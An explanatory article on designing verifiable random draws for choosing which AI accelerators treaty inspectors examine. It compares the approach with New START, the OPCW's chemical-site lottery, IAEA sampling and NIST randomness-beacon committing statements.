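# How to Choose Which AI Chips Inspectors Examine: Random Selection That Both Sides Can Check

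## What the choice of chips must guarantee

An AI chip inspection is an outside check on how a company or state uses the processors that train and run AI models. Data centers hold tens of thousands of these chips, also called accelerators, each with its own serial number. Governments may agree to limit their use, for instance by capping the size of a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), and rival governments will want evidence that the other side is complying. Inspectors cannot examine every chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumed that one inspector might check 1,000 chips a year, so checking 100,000 chips would take a hundred inspectors a year. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021 for all the world's nuclear material.

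Inspectors open a few chips and reason from those to the rest, which works only if nobody has arranged which chips they open. The draw is the whole procedure that produces the sample, from when the operator finalizes the list of chips to when somebody names the ones to open.

### How an inspection runs

The operator, the company or state that owns or runs the chips, first hands over a chip list with the serial number of every accelerator it holds. As each chip works, it stores a log of what it did, called a usage record. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software interrupts the work at random moments, copies the part of the AI model then in memory, and keeps a short fingerprint of the copy. The operator separately keeps a full account of every training run.

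Later the inspector (an international body or the rival state itself) names some serial numbers and gets access to those chips, either at the data center or at a neutral site where the operator ships them. The inspector confirms that each chip has the requested serial number, which also shows that the operator has not secretly sold it. Then the inspector reads the usage record, compares the fingerprints with the operator's account of its training runs, and looks for physical signs of tampering with the logging. A single chip that logged its part in a forbidden run is enough to expose the run, so even a small sample can reveal a violation, and it matters a great deal who picks the sample.

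### 100,000 chips, 4,000 misused, 60 opened

Suppose an operator lists 100,000 accelerators and has used 4,000 of them in a forbidden training run. The inspector will open 60. If the draw is honest, each chip it names has a 96% chance of being a clean one, and the chance that all 60 are clean is about

0.96^60 ≈ 0.086, or 8.6%.

The inspector does not put a chip back before picking the next, so the odds shift very slightly with each pick, but the exact figure still rounds to 8.6%. The inspector therefore catches the operator about 91% of the time, and the average sample contains 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 misused chips.

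The example takes its scale from Shavit, who estimated that an inspector must open 60 chips a year, out of 100,000, for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Such a run would keep about 4,030 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators busy for a year. The example simplifies slightly by assuming that the inspector makes one draw and that every misused chip opened reveals the misuse. Shavit spreads the 60 chips over monthly checks and allows for the roughly one chip in twenty whose log happens to hold no copy from the month in question.

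If the operator learns the 60 serial numbers in advance, it only has to deal with the two or three misused chips in the sample, not all 4,000. It can swap them out or falsely report a hardware failure. If it learns the numbers before the training run starts, it can more easily keep those 60 chips out of the run, giving up 0.06% of its computing capacity, and run whatever it likes on the others. The chance of detection falls from 91% to roughly zero, yet the inspection still looks successful because the inspectors open all 60 chips and find them clean.

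An inspector who controls the sample can also abuse it, either by using all 60 picks on the cluster where a competitor is building its most valuable model, or by sparing a friendly company and opening 60 chips that everybody knows are idle. Operators have reason to worry about the first abuse. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya designs for a worst case in which the inspecting side is a hostile state that wants the operator's model, code and training data.

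Even an honest inspector that controls the sample cannot show that it was honest. Suppose it finds three misused chips in a sample of 60. If the draw was fair, that suggests several thousand misused chips on the full list. If the inspector picked the sample by hand, it is evidence only about those three chips, and the operator can say that the inspector went looking for them. If a hand-picked sample contains no misused chips, a third country cannot tell whether the data center is clean or the inspector was lenient.

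### Five required properties

Two simple procedures help test the requirements. In the first, called *the inspector's laptop picks*, the inspector brings a computer, runs a program that chooses 60 entries from the chip list, and reads out the serial numbers. In the second, called *the operator's server picks*, the operator runs the same program on its own machine and sends over the result. Both procedures fail even if the party running the program is honest.

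The choice must be unpredictable until a stated time. Before then, no party may know anything that makes one set of 60 chips more likely than another, so every chip on the list has the same 60 in 100,000 chance of being chosen. The stated time must come after the operator has fixed the chip list and after the period of use that the inspector wants to check. Otherwise, the operator can plan the misuse around the sample. Making the choice on the operator's server does not meet this requirement, because the operator can run the program the night before. Partial knowledge can be as useful to the operator as full knowledge. If the operator learns only that all 60 chips will come from the north hall, it can put the forbidden run in the south hall.

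The choice must be *unbiased by either party*, meaning that every set of 60 chips keeps the same chance of selection whether a party follows the rules, lies, stalls or walks out. This requirement is separate from unpredictability. If the rules use last week's lottery numbers as the source of chance, neither side has influenced the numbers, but both already know them. An operator that draws the sample on its own server cannot predict any single output, but it can rerun the program until it gets a sample it likes. Each run has an 8.6% chance of missing all 4,000 misused chips, so the operator needs about twelve runs on average to get a sample that includes none of them. An inspector who draws the sample on a laptop can do the same, and needs about seventeen runs on average to get a sample that includes at least one chip from a particular cluster of 100. Cryptographers call this kind of retrying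 "grinding".

*Checkable by outsiders.* Anyone with the published documents can recompute the 60 serial numbers and confirm that nobody chose the inputs to get a particular result. The second check is harder. If the inspector published its program and the random number it used, an outsider could rerun the program and get the same 60 chips, but could not tell whether the inspector used the first random number its laptop produced or tried 500 and kept the one that gave the chips it wanted.

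*Certain to finish.* The draw must produce a sample by a fixed deadline, even if one party stops cooperating halfway. Suppose the operator's server crashes just after the operator has seen an unwelcome result. If the rules allow a fresh draw after a crash, the operator's chance of escape rises from 8.6% to about 16.5%, and each further redraw raises it again. The laptop can fail too, or customs officers might hold it for a week. Shavit would treat a refusal to comply as an indication of guilt in itself, as in a financial audit. That seems right for an open refusal, but a crash is harder to judge. Cankaya points out that a cheater who can pass off anomalies as malfunctions has less to fear, while an inspector who treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation will soon wreck the agreement. A procedure that can finish without the missing party is better, because nobody then has to judge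 that party's motives.

Where needed, the choice must stay *secret until access*, meaning that nobody who might warn the operator learns which chips were drawn until the inspector has control of them. Running the draw on the operator's server cannot meet this requirement, because the operator sees the result first. The laptop can meet it if the inspector runs the draw at the door of the data center and the operator has not broken into the laptop.

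How much this last property matters depends on what the operator could still change. If the fingerprint of a usage record was sent off-site months ago, a week's warning does not help the operator rewrite the record. If the inspector is checking that a chip is physically present and that nobody has opened its casing, a day's warning may give the operator enough time to hide a problem. Secrecy also conflicts with outside checking, because the 60 serial numbers kept secret on Monday must be public by Friday so that anyone can check how they were chosen.

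### Hashes, commitments, signatures and seeds

The repairs for these failures draw on a few pieces of standard cryptography.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, whether one serial number or the whole chip list, into a string of 256 bits. Change one digit of the input and the output changes beyond recognition. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint from the data, but nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. So if the operator publishes the hash of its chip list on 1 March, it cannot bring out an altered list on 1 April and claim that it was the original. (A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, extends this to long lists whose entries the operator wants to open one at a time.)

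A bare hash is bad at keeping secrets, though. Suppose the operator has to fix a number between 1 and 100,000 without showing it, and publishes the number's hash. The inspector hashes all 100,000 candidates, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second, and sees which one matches. The remedy is to attach a long random secret to the number before hashing:

commitment = hash(secret, value).

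Now the inspector would also have to guess the secret, and a 256-bit secret is too long to guess. A *commitment* like this hides the value until its owner opens it, and stops the owner from changing the value in the meantime. To open the commitment, the operator publishes the secret and the value, and everyone recomputes the hash. In a commit-reveal protocol, several parties commit to random numbers this way, then open their commitments and combine the numbers.

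The holder of a private key can add a *digital signature* to a document, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly this document. It does not show that the document is true or fair, so if the operator's server draws the sample, the operator's signature on it does not show that the chips were chosen fairly.

The *seed* is the random number from which a fixed program computes the sample. One seed is enough for any number of picks, because the program can hash it together with the number 1, then with 2, then with 3, and so on, and use each output to pick a chip from the list. Cryptographers call this pseudorandom expansion. The outputs look random to anyone who lacks the seed, but the same seed, list and program give the same 60 chips on every computer, so outsiders can check the result.

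It also means that all of the uncertainty is in the seed, because the program adds none. If the seed is six decimal digits, there are a million possible seeds, so an operator can compute all the resulting samples in advance and mark the roughly 86,000 that miss every misused chip. If the operator has any influence over the digits, it can then steer toward one of those samples. A 256-bit seed makes such a table impossible, but the extra length doesn't help if one party chose the bits. One possible source for the seed is a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a fresh, signed random number at fixed times.

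### What AI verification proposals say about the draw

The basic pattern, in which the owner declares and the inspector checks, comes to AI from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how it works there. States report how much nuclear material they hold and where, or the number, types and locations of their missiles, and inspectors regularly compare the report with what they find on site. According to Baker, the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors missed some serious violations, mostly at sites that states had never declared. Baker also lists pressures that shaped negotiations over these systems, including effectiveness, cost, the protection of secrets and a wish to "limit partiality", which is the same concern as the one about the inspector's laptop. The executive summary covers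 declarations, measurements and visits, but not how inspectors should pick among declared items.

Shavit's technical system follows the same pattern and depends heavily on the random sample. The inspecting party, whom Shavit calls the Verifier, examines "a sufficient random sample" of the chips, and the formula for the sample's size assumes that the sample is random. Shavit does not say in the main text who generates the randomness, by what method, or how the operator could check it. The wording suggests that the choice is made on the inspector's laptop, since the Verifier requests chips by serial number. One of the two options for access is to ship the chosen chips to a neutral site, which also means that the operator learns the serial numbers while it still has the chips.

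Shavit addresses this sort of problem elsewhere in the same design. The chips must record their memory at random times, because an operator that knew the schedule could swap in a fake model just before each recording. The same argument applies to which chips an inspector opens. Shavit calls the proposal a high-level design, so this is a gap in the detail and not a mistake in the idea.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed a low-technology version that states could start on without waiting for new chips. Countries report their data centers, count the chips, and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit to confirm the presence of "a random sample of the expected chips", since the main aim is to detect missing chips. The passage describing this version does not say who draws the sample or how. This omission matters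 because Scher and Thiergart have in mind a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on defeating verification, and such a state would try to break into any laptop the inspector used for the draw.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty, with fifteen articles and commentary, that provides much of what a draw would need. Under Article V, each state submits a register of every chip cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days. Article VII provides for continuous checks at the declared sites, with methods such as resident inspectors, cameras, and rerunning computations the operator has declared. But no article provides for a random draw of chips, and Article VII does not specify how to choose which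 declared computations to rerun. A technical body under the agreement sets and updates the methods, so it could add a draw later unless the United States or China vetoed it.

For suspicious sites, the draft relies on challenge inspections, which are targeted deliberately. A state requests one based on credible information, and the agreement's Executive Council must approve it by consensus. No state faces more than 20 a year. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so under that text either could block an inspection of its own sites. Challenge inspections can reach chips that are missing from the list, which a random draw cannot. But they are a biased way to choose what to examine, and the process may not finish. A state that is never challenged also has not shown that it is complying.

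Cankaya's design comes closest to a working random draw because it fixes the evidence before selecting from it. Devices on the data center's network cables hash all incoming and outgoing traffic. Both sides receive the signed hashes, while the traffic stays with the operator. At any later date, the inspecting side can challenge a random subset of the hashes. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own facility, which reruns the work and releases little more than a verdict. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the operator fails the challenge. As in the running example, Cankaya gives the chance of catching at least one violation as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of checks and p is the share of violations.

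Once the evidence is fixed, an operator gains much less from early warning because it can no longer rewrite what it did. But an operator that could predict the challenges before doing the work would still schedule the forbidden work around them. The inspecting party issues the challenges, and Cankaya does not specify where its random choice comes from or how the operator could confirm that it was random. The operator can optionally label hashes by the kind of data they belong to, which Cankaya says is meant to let the inspecting party aim challenges at particular kinds. Targeted challenges may well help find violations, but they are not a random sample, so the formula does not apply to them.

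Cankaya discusses the source of randomness only for an optional extra check, in which a device queries a server about the contents of its memory. One open problem listed for that check is how to generate one-time random numbers that the operator cannot predict. Choosing which hashes to challenge also requires numbers the operator cannot predict, and the inspecting side would have to be unable to steer them.

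## Random draws and inspectors' own choices in existing treaties

The parties have to decide how much of the choice to leave to chance before they design a fair draw. Weapons treaties differ widely on this. Under New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the inspectors chose what to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors pick ordinary chemical plants by a lottery in which some plants are more likely to be drawn than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) samples nuclear material at random and, at some plants, also randomizes the dates of its visits.

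### Free choice under START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 and its successor New START, which took effect in 2011, relied on declarations that inspectors checked in person. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, so inspectors typically checked whether one missile carried its declared number of warheads. The table below shows the inspection timetable for a base with land-based missiles, as given in the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

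| When | What happens | What the host now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Each side updates a shared database of its missiles, launchers and bombers | Nothing about any visit |
| At least 32 hours before arrival | The inspecting side announces when its team will land | A visit is coming |
| Within 4 hours of landing | The team leader names the site in writing | The site |
| Within 1 hour of that | The host freezes movement at the site | The site, but not the missile |
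| Within 24 hours of the naming | The host delivers the team to the site | The same |
| Within 1 hour of reaching the site | The host states in writing how many warheads each deployed missile carries, and the team leader then names one missile | The missile |

The host commits to a figure for every missile at the base before the team leader names one, so it cannot tailor the figure to the missile that inspectors will see. It cannot easily swap the missile either, because once the freeze starts, it may not take missiles or mobile launchers off the site, open silo doors, or begin work on warheads. As soon as the team leader chooses a missile, the freeze ends for everything else.

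The host does get some warning. Each country has two airports of entry, and each airport serves an agreed list of sites, so the flight plan rules out part of the country a day or more before the team names a site. The host could also move its weapons elsewhere in advance. The treaty therefore lets the team name another site served by the same airport, or fly home without using up one of its yearly visits, if fewer than half of the base's deployed land-based missiles are there. The threshold is 30% for submarine missiles and 70% for bombers.

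Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other places, such as storage and repair sites, with limits on repeat visits. Under the older START treaty, the team leader likewise named the bombers to be inspected during the preliminaries on site, and those aircraft could not leave until inspectors had seen them.

None of this is random in the statistical sense. The host cannot predict the choice because another government makes it in secret. The team leader may have rolled dice, followed a satellite photograph or obeyed an order from home, and nobody outside that government can tell which. People also have habits, so after a few years the host has a record of which bases the other side prefers and can adjust its guesses. For example, if an inspector freely chooses the same kind of base every spring, the host can predict the next choice fairly well.

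Two governments can accept this because each chooses what to inspect on the other's territory and only has to satisfy itself. Both used the right heavily at first. In the treaty's first eleven months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). But when an international body inspects a company's data center, the company cannot inspect the body in return.

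The small quota also explains why neither side wanted a lottery. Suppose a host hid extra warheads on 4% of its missiles, the same share as the misused chips in the running example. Ten random picks would have only a 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%, chance of finding at least one such missile. At that sample size, a good satellite photograph helps inspectors more than a random draw does. With 60 picks, the chance rises to 91%, which is high enough for a random draw to be useful on its own.

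According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*, the United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. It detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's limits, but without inspections it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a US response to Russia's offer to keep the limits informally, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). No talks on a successor had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese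 presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

### The chemical weapons lottery

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not choose all its inspections at random. Facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, which the convention restricts to a tonne per country, get systematic inspections and on-site instruments. The convention bases the frequency of inspections on the risk at each facility.

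Chance plays a part in choosing among a much larger group, the "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary organic chemicals in bulk. Few of these sites give particular reason for suspicion, and there are far too many to visit them all. Sengupta (2018) cites OPCW figures showing that inspectors visited 521 of more than 4,560 such sites between April 2000 and December 2007, or about one in nine. A data center full of identical chips is more like this group than like a missile base.

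Part IX of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires OPCW staff to select these sites at random, for instance with specially designed software. It lists three weighting factors: a fair geographical spread, what the staff know about each site, and proposals by member states. No site may receive more than two of these inspections a year. Each country also has a yearly ceiling of three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 inspections if that is lower (the count includes sites that make certain listed industrial chemicals). A country with 20 sites can therefore get up to four inspections a year, enough to cover 20% of its sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can get up to 20, enough to cover 2%.

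The OPCW must give at least 120 hours' notice before inspectors reach the site. Five days is a long time compared with New START.

The current method dates from OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) and has applied to inspections since January 2012. Staff first give every site a relevance score based on how many plants it has, how much they produce, what kinds of product they make, and whether any makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A recent inspection lowers the score by reducing one of the factors, which drops from 1 to 0.2 if inspectors came two years ago.

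Staff then rank the sites in each country that inspectors have never visited and divide them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D. Staff reserve a share of the year's inspections for repeat visits to pool D. This share was 5% up to 2011, and a later OPCW presentation gives 20%. Of the remaining inspections, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. Even a low-ranked site therefore has a small chance of a visit, which keeps its owner careful.

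The geographical weighting works through a square root. Within each pool, a country gets

points = 1 + ½ × √(number of its sites in the pool).

A country with 4 sites gets 2 points and a country with 100 sites gets 6. The larger country has 25 times the sites but three times the points, so on this factor a site in the smaller country is about eight times as likely to be chosen as a site in the larger one. Staff compute a second set of points in the same way from the relevance scores. Each country's chance in a single draw is the average of its shares of the two kinds of points. Staff divide the part from geographical points equally among the country's sites, and the part from relevance points in proportion to the sites' relevance scores.

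Such weights would change the odds for chips as well. Say the operator's 100,000 accelerators sit in two data centers, one with 90,000 chips and one with 10,000, and the inspector applies the square-root rule to the two buildings. The large building gets 151 points and the small one 51, so the large building gets about three-quarters of the 60 picks even though it holds nine-tenths of the chips. If the operator knows the rule and puts all 4,000 misused chips there, the operator's chance of escaping detection rises from 8.6% to about 13%. Weighting may still be worth it when some chips deserve a closer look, but it helps only if the weights follow risk, which has little to do with geographical balance.

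The OPCW's results show some of this tension. According to its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), high-relevance sites made up 22% of the sites open to inspection but were assigned 40% of the inspections planned for 2022. The pools therefore directed inspectors toward more relevant sites, but within the pools the relevance score had almost no effect. In pool A, low-scoring sites made up 14% of the total but received 25% of the inspections, probably because many of them were in countries with few sites.

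The national ceilings also distort the draw. When a country reached its limit, staff reassigned the surplus inspections to other countries in the order of selection. In the 2022 plan, this step lowered the correlation between a country's number of sites and its number of inspections from 0.98 to 0.89.

Member states have argued about the method for years. The method originally picked a country first and then a site within it, which India questioned in consultations in 2004. The OPCW moved to a single step for inspections from 2008. Some states later complained that inspectors kept returning to the same sites. Repeats are normal in any random draw, but they may well not seem normal to a plant manager who has had two visits in three years. In 2019 the OPCW changed the method to make a recently inspected site less likely, though still possible, to be selected again.

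A state that suspects manipulation can check the weights, because the 2011 document gives the formulas down to the single site, but the document does not specify where the random numbers come from or how a member state could confirm them. The OPCW's draw is close to the case of the inspector's laptop, with an international organization controlling the laptop.

### Random samples and mailbox declarations at the IAEA

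IAEA inspectors who check a store of nuclear material start from the operator's itemized list, sort the items into groups of the same kind, and measure a random sample from each group. A common approximation for the size of the sample is

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d)),

where N is the number of items in the group, d is the number of items that a cheat would have to falsify, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspector will accept. With N = 100,000, d = 4,000 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 58 chips, close to the 60 of the running example. The inspector does not need to know d in advance. It starts from the smallest violation that matters, such as the material for one bomb, and works out how many items that would take. For chips, d is the number of accelerators that a forbidden training run would need.

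This works well when the items stay in place. In an enrichment plant or a fuel factory, however, material moves through every day, and an operator who knows the date of the next inspection can make sure nothing undeclared happens that day. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, judged that the methods then used at gas centrifuge plants for enriching uranium gave too small a chance of detecting undeclared production. Their remedy builds on a practice that some fuel factories and similar plants had followed for two decades, in which the operator sends the IAEA a daily declaration of the plant's status through a secure electronic "mailbox".

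The operator files a declaration each day before it knows whether inspectors will come. Inspectors arrive on random days at short notice and compare the latest declaration with what they find on the floor, so a visit could expose a false declaration within hours. If the operator files false declarations on 60 days of the year and inspectors come on 12 different random days, the chance that they miss all 60 false days is about 11%.

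For a data center, the equivalent would be a daily filing of what each group of chips was doing. Uranium cylinders leave the plant, so nuclear inspectors depend on the operator agreeing to hold them for a while. Usage records can stay in place for months, so an inspector who arrives in June could draw a day in February. The operator must not be able to replace a filing afterwards. Sending a hash of it would be enough to ensure this, as in a missile silo scheme from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

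A mailbox also separates the choice of which chips to open from the choice of which day to examine. An operator that can predict the day gains a lot even if the chips are chosen perfectly at random.

### What free choice gains and what it costs

An inspector who picks freely can act on evidence. Suppose satellite images or a whistleblower suggest that the forbidden run took place in one hall with 10,000 of the 100,000 chips. If all 4,000 misused chips are there, ten random picks from that hall have a 0.6^10, or 0.6%, chance of missing them all, which is lower than the chance with 60 random picks from all 100,000 chips. A random draw would not take the tip into account, so only about six of its 60 picks would fall in that hall. It seems hard to defend a system that makes an inspector with strong evidence of a violation examine other chips instead.

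However, evidence can be misleading, and operators can plant it. If inspectors go where power consumption is high, an operator can run a permitted, power-intensive workload in one hall to divert attention from a forbidden run in another. Such a decoy does not affect a random draw. Random selection also covers cases with no satellite image or whistleblower, which may well be most cases.

The political objection to free choice is that inspectors might use it to gather intelligence. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the verification value of information from its intelligence value. Data about a weapon's performance may be very useful to a rival even if they don't show whether the owner is complying. During the US debate on New START, some critics feared that inspections would give Russia too much information about American forces. To limit what inspectors could learn, the treaty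 allowed them to speak to staff only through escorts, let the host cover the warheads, and allowed only the host's people to take photographs. An AI company has a similar worry that inspectors will learn too much about its newest model.

Even without trying to steal secrets, a rival could use inspections to harass the other side by choosing chips that would interrupt an important training run. If the chips are chosen by a random draw that both sides can check, there is no basis for accusing inspectors of doing this.

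Parties to the chemical weapons treaty have accepted random selection of inspection sites for more than two decades, but they have not agreed on how governments may influence it. The third weighting factor in the treaty's annex, proposals by member states, would give governments a say in which sites the OPCW visits. In the 2004 consultations, Italy objected that letting OPCW staff and member states allot points against individual countries could politicize the process. The 2007 method was an interim measure until states reached agreement. The 2011 revision left the proposals out and kept the interim status, and the OPCW still called the method interim in its report on the inspections planned for 2022.

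### A random quota and a capped quota of picks

A compromise is to select most of the sample at random, let the inspector choose a smaller, fixed share, and label each sampled chip to show how it was chosen. For example, a random draw from the full list could select 50 of the 60 chips, and the inspector could pick the other ten.

Drawing 50 random chips instead of 60, to make room for the inspector's ten picks, lowers the draw's chance of catching at least one of the 4,000 misused chips from 91% to 87%. In the example of the tip about the hall, suppose the operator is cheating and a wrong tip makes the ten picks worthless. The mixed sample then beats 60 random chips if the tip has better than about a one-in-three chance of being right. With a weaker lead, the inspector does better with 60 random chips, so the rules could let it convert its picks into random ones if it announces this before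 the draw.

Each part of this scheme exists in some treaty, but no treaty contains the whole scheme. New START capped the inspectors' picks but had no random component. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a random component and, separately, challenge inspections under Article IX, which the annex explicitly exempts from the limit of two random inspections per site. For chips, it would make more sense to cap the inspectors' picks and leave random selection uncapped. A cap on random selection helps whoever has the most to hide, as the country with 1,000 chemical sites shows, while a cap on picks limits only the part that operators have reason to fear. The rules could also limit how many picks come from any one cluster, for instance to three of the ten.

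Labeling each chip as randomly drawn or hand-picked keeps the picks from distorting the estimate of how many chips were misused. Suppose the 50 random chips include two misused ones and the ten picks include six. Based on the random chips alone, inspectors would estimate that the operator misused about 4% of the list, or 4,000 chips. If they pooled the two groups, they would get eight out of 60 and estimate more than 13,000, over three times as many. The picks can still prove a violation, but they cannot show how common misuse is because they were not chosen at random.

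Labels also protect the operator. If anyone can recompute the 50 random serial numbers, inspectors cannot hide an eleventh pick of their own among them, and the operator can count how often they deliberately chose its most valuable cluster. This works only if the draw covers the full list, including any hall the inspectors already suspect.

Because the inspector's own picks aren't used in the estimate, the inspector can wait for the random results before making them. If those results reveal a misused chip in one rack, that is a good reason to open the neighboring racks. Waiting is somewhat risky because the operator also learns what the inspector has found and may start removing evidence. The freeze on moving chips would therefore have to last until the inspector has used or waived all ten picks.

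Labelling the inspector's picks shows the operator where the inspector's suspicion lies. If all ten come from one rack that only four employees knew about, the operator will soon question those four employees. An unlabelled sample would hide the source better, but then nobody could check the draw. The inspector can instead use two or three of its picks on chips it has no reason to suspect, though these will probably turn up nothing.

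## Fixing the chip list and the rules before the draw

Even a perfectly random number does not make the randomly drawn part of the sample fair if one party can still influence the selection after seeing the number. Suppose the selection program uses the number to pick row 417 of the chip list. An operator that can still edit the list can put a clean chip in that row. An inspector who can still edit the program can make it count from the bottom of the list instead of the top. An inspector who never announced which day's number would be used can wait for a number they prefer.

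According to Brandão's *Randomness Beacon Applications* (2021), the random number in a public audit has to come with a precise description of a deterministic process, one that always gives the same output for the same input. The two sides therefore have to settle everything except the number before anybody can know it.

### The committing statement, item by item

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written a detailed procedure for fixing the list and the rules before a draw. It runs a randomness beacon that issues a new output, called a pulse, every minute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the project aims to stop auditors from biasing selections or being accused of it, and to stop the people they audit from knowing the selections in advance.

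*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), which NIST still listed as a draft in 2025, describes the procedure. Before the pulse appears, the user writes a *committing statement* that fixes the data, the source of the number, the program and the use of the result, and then publishes a hash of the statement. The draft's example is an election audit in which officials choose precincts for a hand recount. The table adapts each item in the statement to the running example.

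| Item | In the election audit | Wording for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| List | A precinct map and a voter spreadsheet, each with its file name, size and hash | File 1 is the chip list of 8 March 2027, with 100,000 serial numbers in rows 1 to 100,000. Its SHA-256 hash is [...]. |
| Sample size | 16 precincts | The program names 100 rows in order. The first 60 are the sample and the other 40 are reserves. |
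| Source and time | The NIST pulse of 4 July 2018, 12:00:00.000 | The NIST pulse of 15 March 2027, 12:00:00.000 UTC. |
| Program | The hash of the program | The selection program is File 2. Its SHA-256 hash is [...]. |
| Use of the output | Each output is the number of a precinct to audit by hand | Each output is a row number in File 1. Inspectors will open that chip and read its usage record for December to February. |
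| Fallback | A rule for a missing pulse or a beacon that shuts down | If the beacon publishes no pulse with that timestamp, the next pulse it publishes counts. If it publishes none within 24 hours, the parties use [a second named beacon]. |

Chips arrive, break and leave every week, so the parties have to specify which version of the chip list the draw will use. The order of the rows does not matter, so an operator can sort its chips by hall or by serial number. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, picks one of its committees by public draw, and its members once argued about whether an alphabetical list was random enough. Eastlake (2006), in *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*, replied that any order works if the numbered list is fixed and public before the random data are available, because the list only matches numbers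 to names. Duplicates do matter, because a chip in two rows is about twice as likely to be drawn. If the list is confidential, the operator can publish a commitment to it instead.

The agreement should fix the sample size before the draw. If the operator could argue afterward that the agreement meant only 20 chips, its chance of escaping detection would rise from 8.6% to 44%.

The rules need to name the source of randomness and the exact time, including the time zone, because "noon on the 15th" is a different moment in Beijing than in Washington. In one example in the NIST draft, the statement refers to the pulse of 22 February 2019, but the formula below it uses the pulse of 4 July 2018. A mistake like this in a real draw would let each side insist on the pulse it preferred.

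Kelsey and colleagues require the selection program to be entirely deterministic, so it must not read the clock or generate its own random numbers. Publishing the hash of the exact file prevents a later edit, even one presented as a bug fix, from changing the sample.

If the rules don't specify whether the rows of the chip list are numbered from 0 or 1, the same random output can produce two different samples. An operator who can choose the numbering after the draw gains as much as from a redraw.

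The draft lists exceptional conditions among the things to specify in advance, but its step-by-step recipe for the statement omits them, so the parties have to add a fallback for them. The fallback should depend on a public fact, such as whether the beacon published the pulse. If it depended on whether the operator received the pulse, an operator that disliked the result could trigger the fallback by falsely reporting a network failure.

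### Why the seed includes the hash of the statement

Once the pulse is out, anyone can compute the seed:

H = hash(committing statement)

seed = hash(H, pulse)

(Elsewhere in the draft, H is the hash of the program and the statement together. Either version works, since the statement already contains the program's hash, but the parties must pick one.)

The seed formula includes H as well as the pulse, so any edit to the list changes the list's hash, which changes H, the seed and all 60 rows. If the seed were the pulse alone, it would stay the same when the list changed. An operator with access to the list after the pulse could then look up the 60 chosen rows and fill them with clean chips in a single edit.

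Without H, inspectors who used the same noon pulse for ten data centers with lists of the same length would also select the same row numbers in all ten. Including H also means that a dishonest beacon operator that prepared its pulses before H existed could not have chosen them to influence this draw.

But H has to be public before the pulse. Adding one space to the statement gives a new H and therefore a completely new sample, so a party that could reword the statement after the pulse could try as many samples as it liked. It makes sense for both sides to sign H and for each to send a copy to outsiders, so that nobody can dispute when it appeared.

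### Grinding over minutes and lists

Suppose the inspector publishes the list and the program properly but writes only that the draw will use "a pulse from 15 March". The beacon publishes 24 × 60 = 1,440 pulses that day. A given chip has a 60 in 100,000 chance of being in any one sample, so the chance that at least one of the day's pulses selects it is

1 − (1 − 0.0006)^1440 ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

An inspector who could choose from a whole week of pulses would have a 99.8% chance of finding a suitable one. If the target is any chip in a competitor's most valuable cluster of 100, about 84 of the day's pulses are suitable, and two or three of those select at least two chips from the cluster. An outsider who checks the draw later will find a genuine pulse and a correct calculation.

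The operator gains even more from the same freedom, because about 124 of the 1,440 pulses miss all 4,000 misused chips.

The operator can also grind by editing the list. Even with H in the formula, an operator that edits the list after seeing the pulse needs only about 12 tries on average to get a draw that misses every misused chip, the same as when it reruns the program on its own server. A computer can make those tries in seconds, and the edits can look innocent, such as correcting a typing error or removing a chip sent for repair.

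A chip operator can manipulate the draw with only a few doubtful entries on the list. *On 3797 alternatives* (Rescorla, 2023) describes the equivalent attack on the IETF's committee. Ten allies volunteer, wait until the rest of the list is settled, and then work out which of them should withdraw. If they already know the random number, they can choose among 2^10 = 1,024 committees. A chip operator needs far fewer options. With four chips that it can plausibly keep on the list or strike off, it has 16 possible lists, and the chance that at least one of them leaves every misused chip unselected is about 76%.

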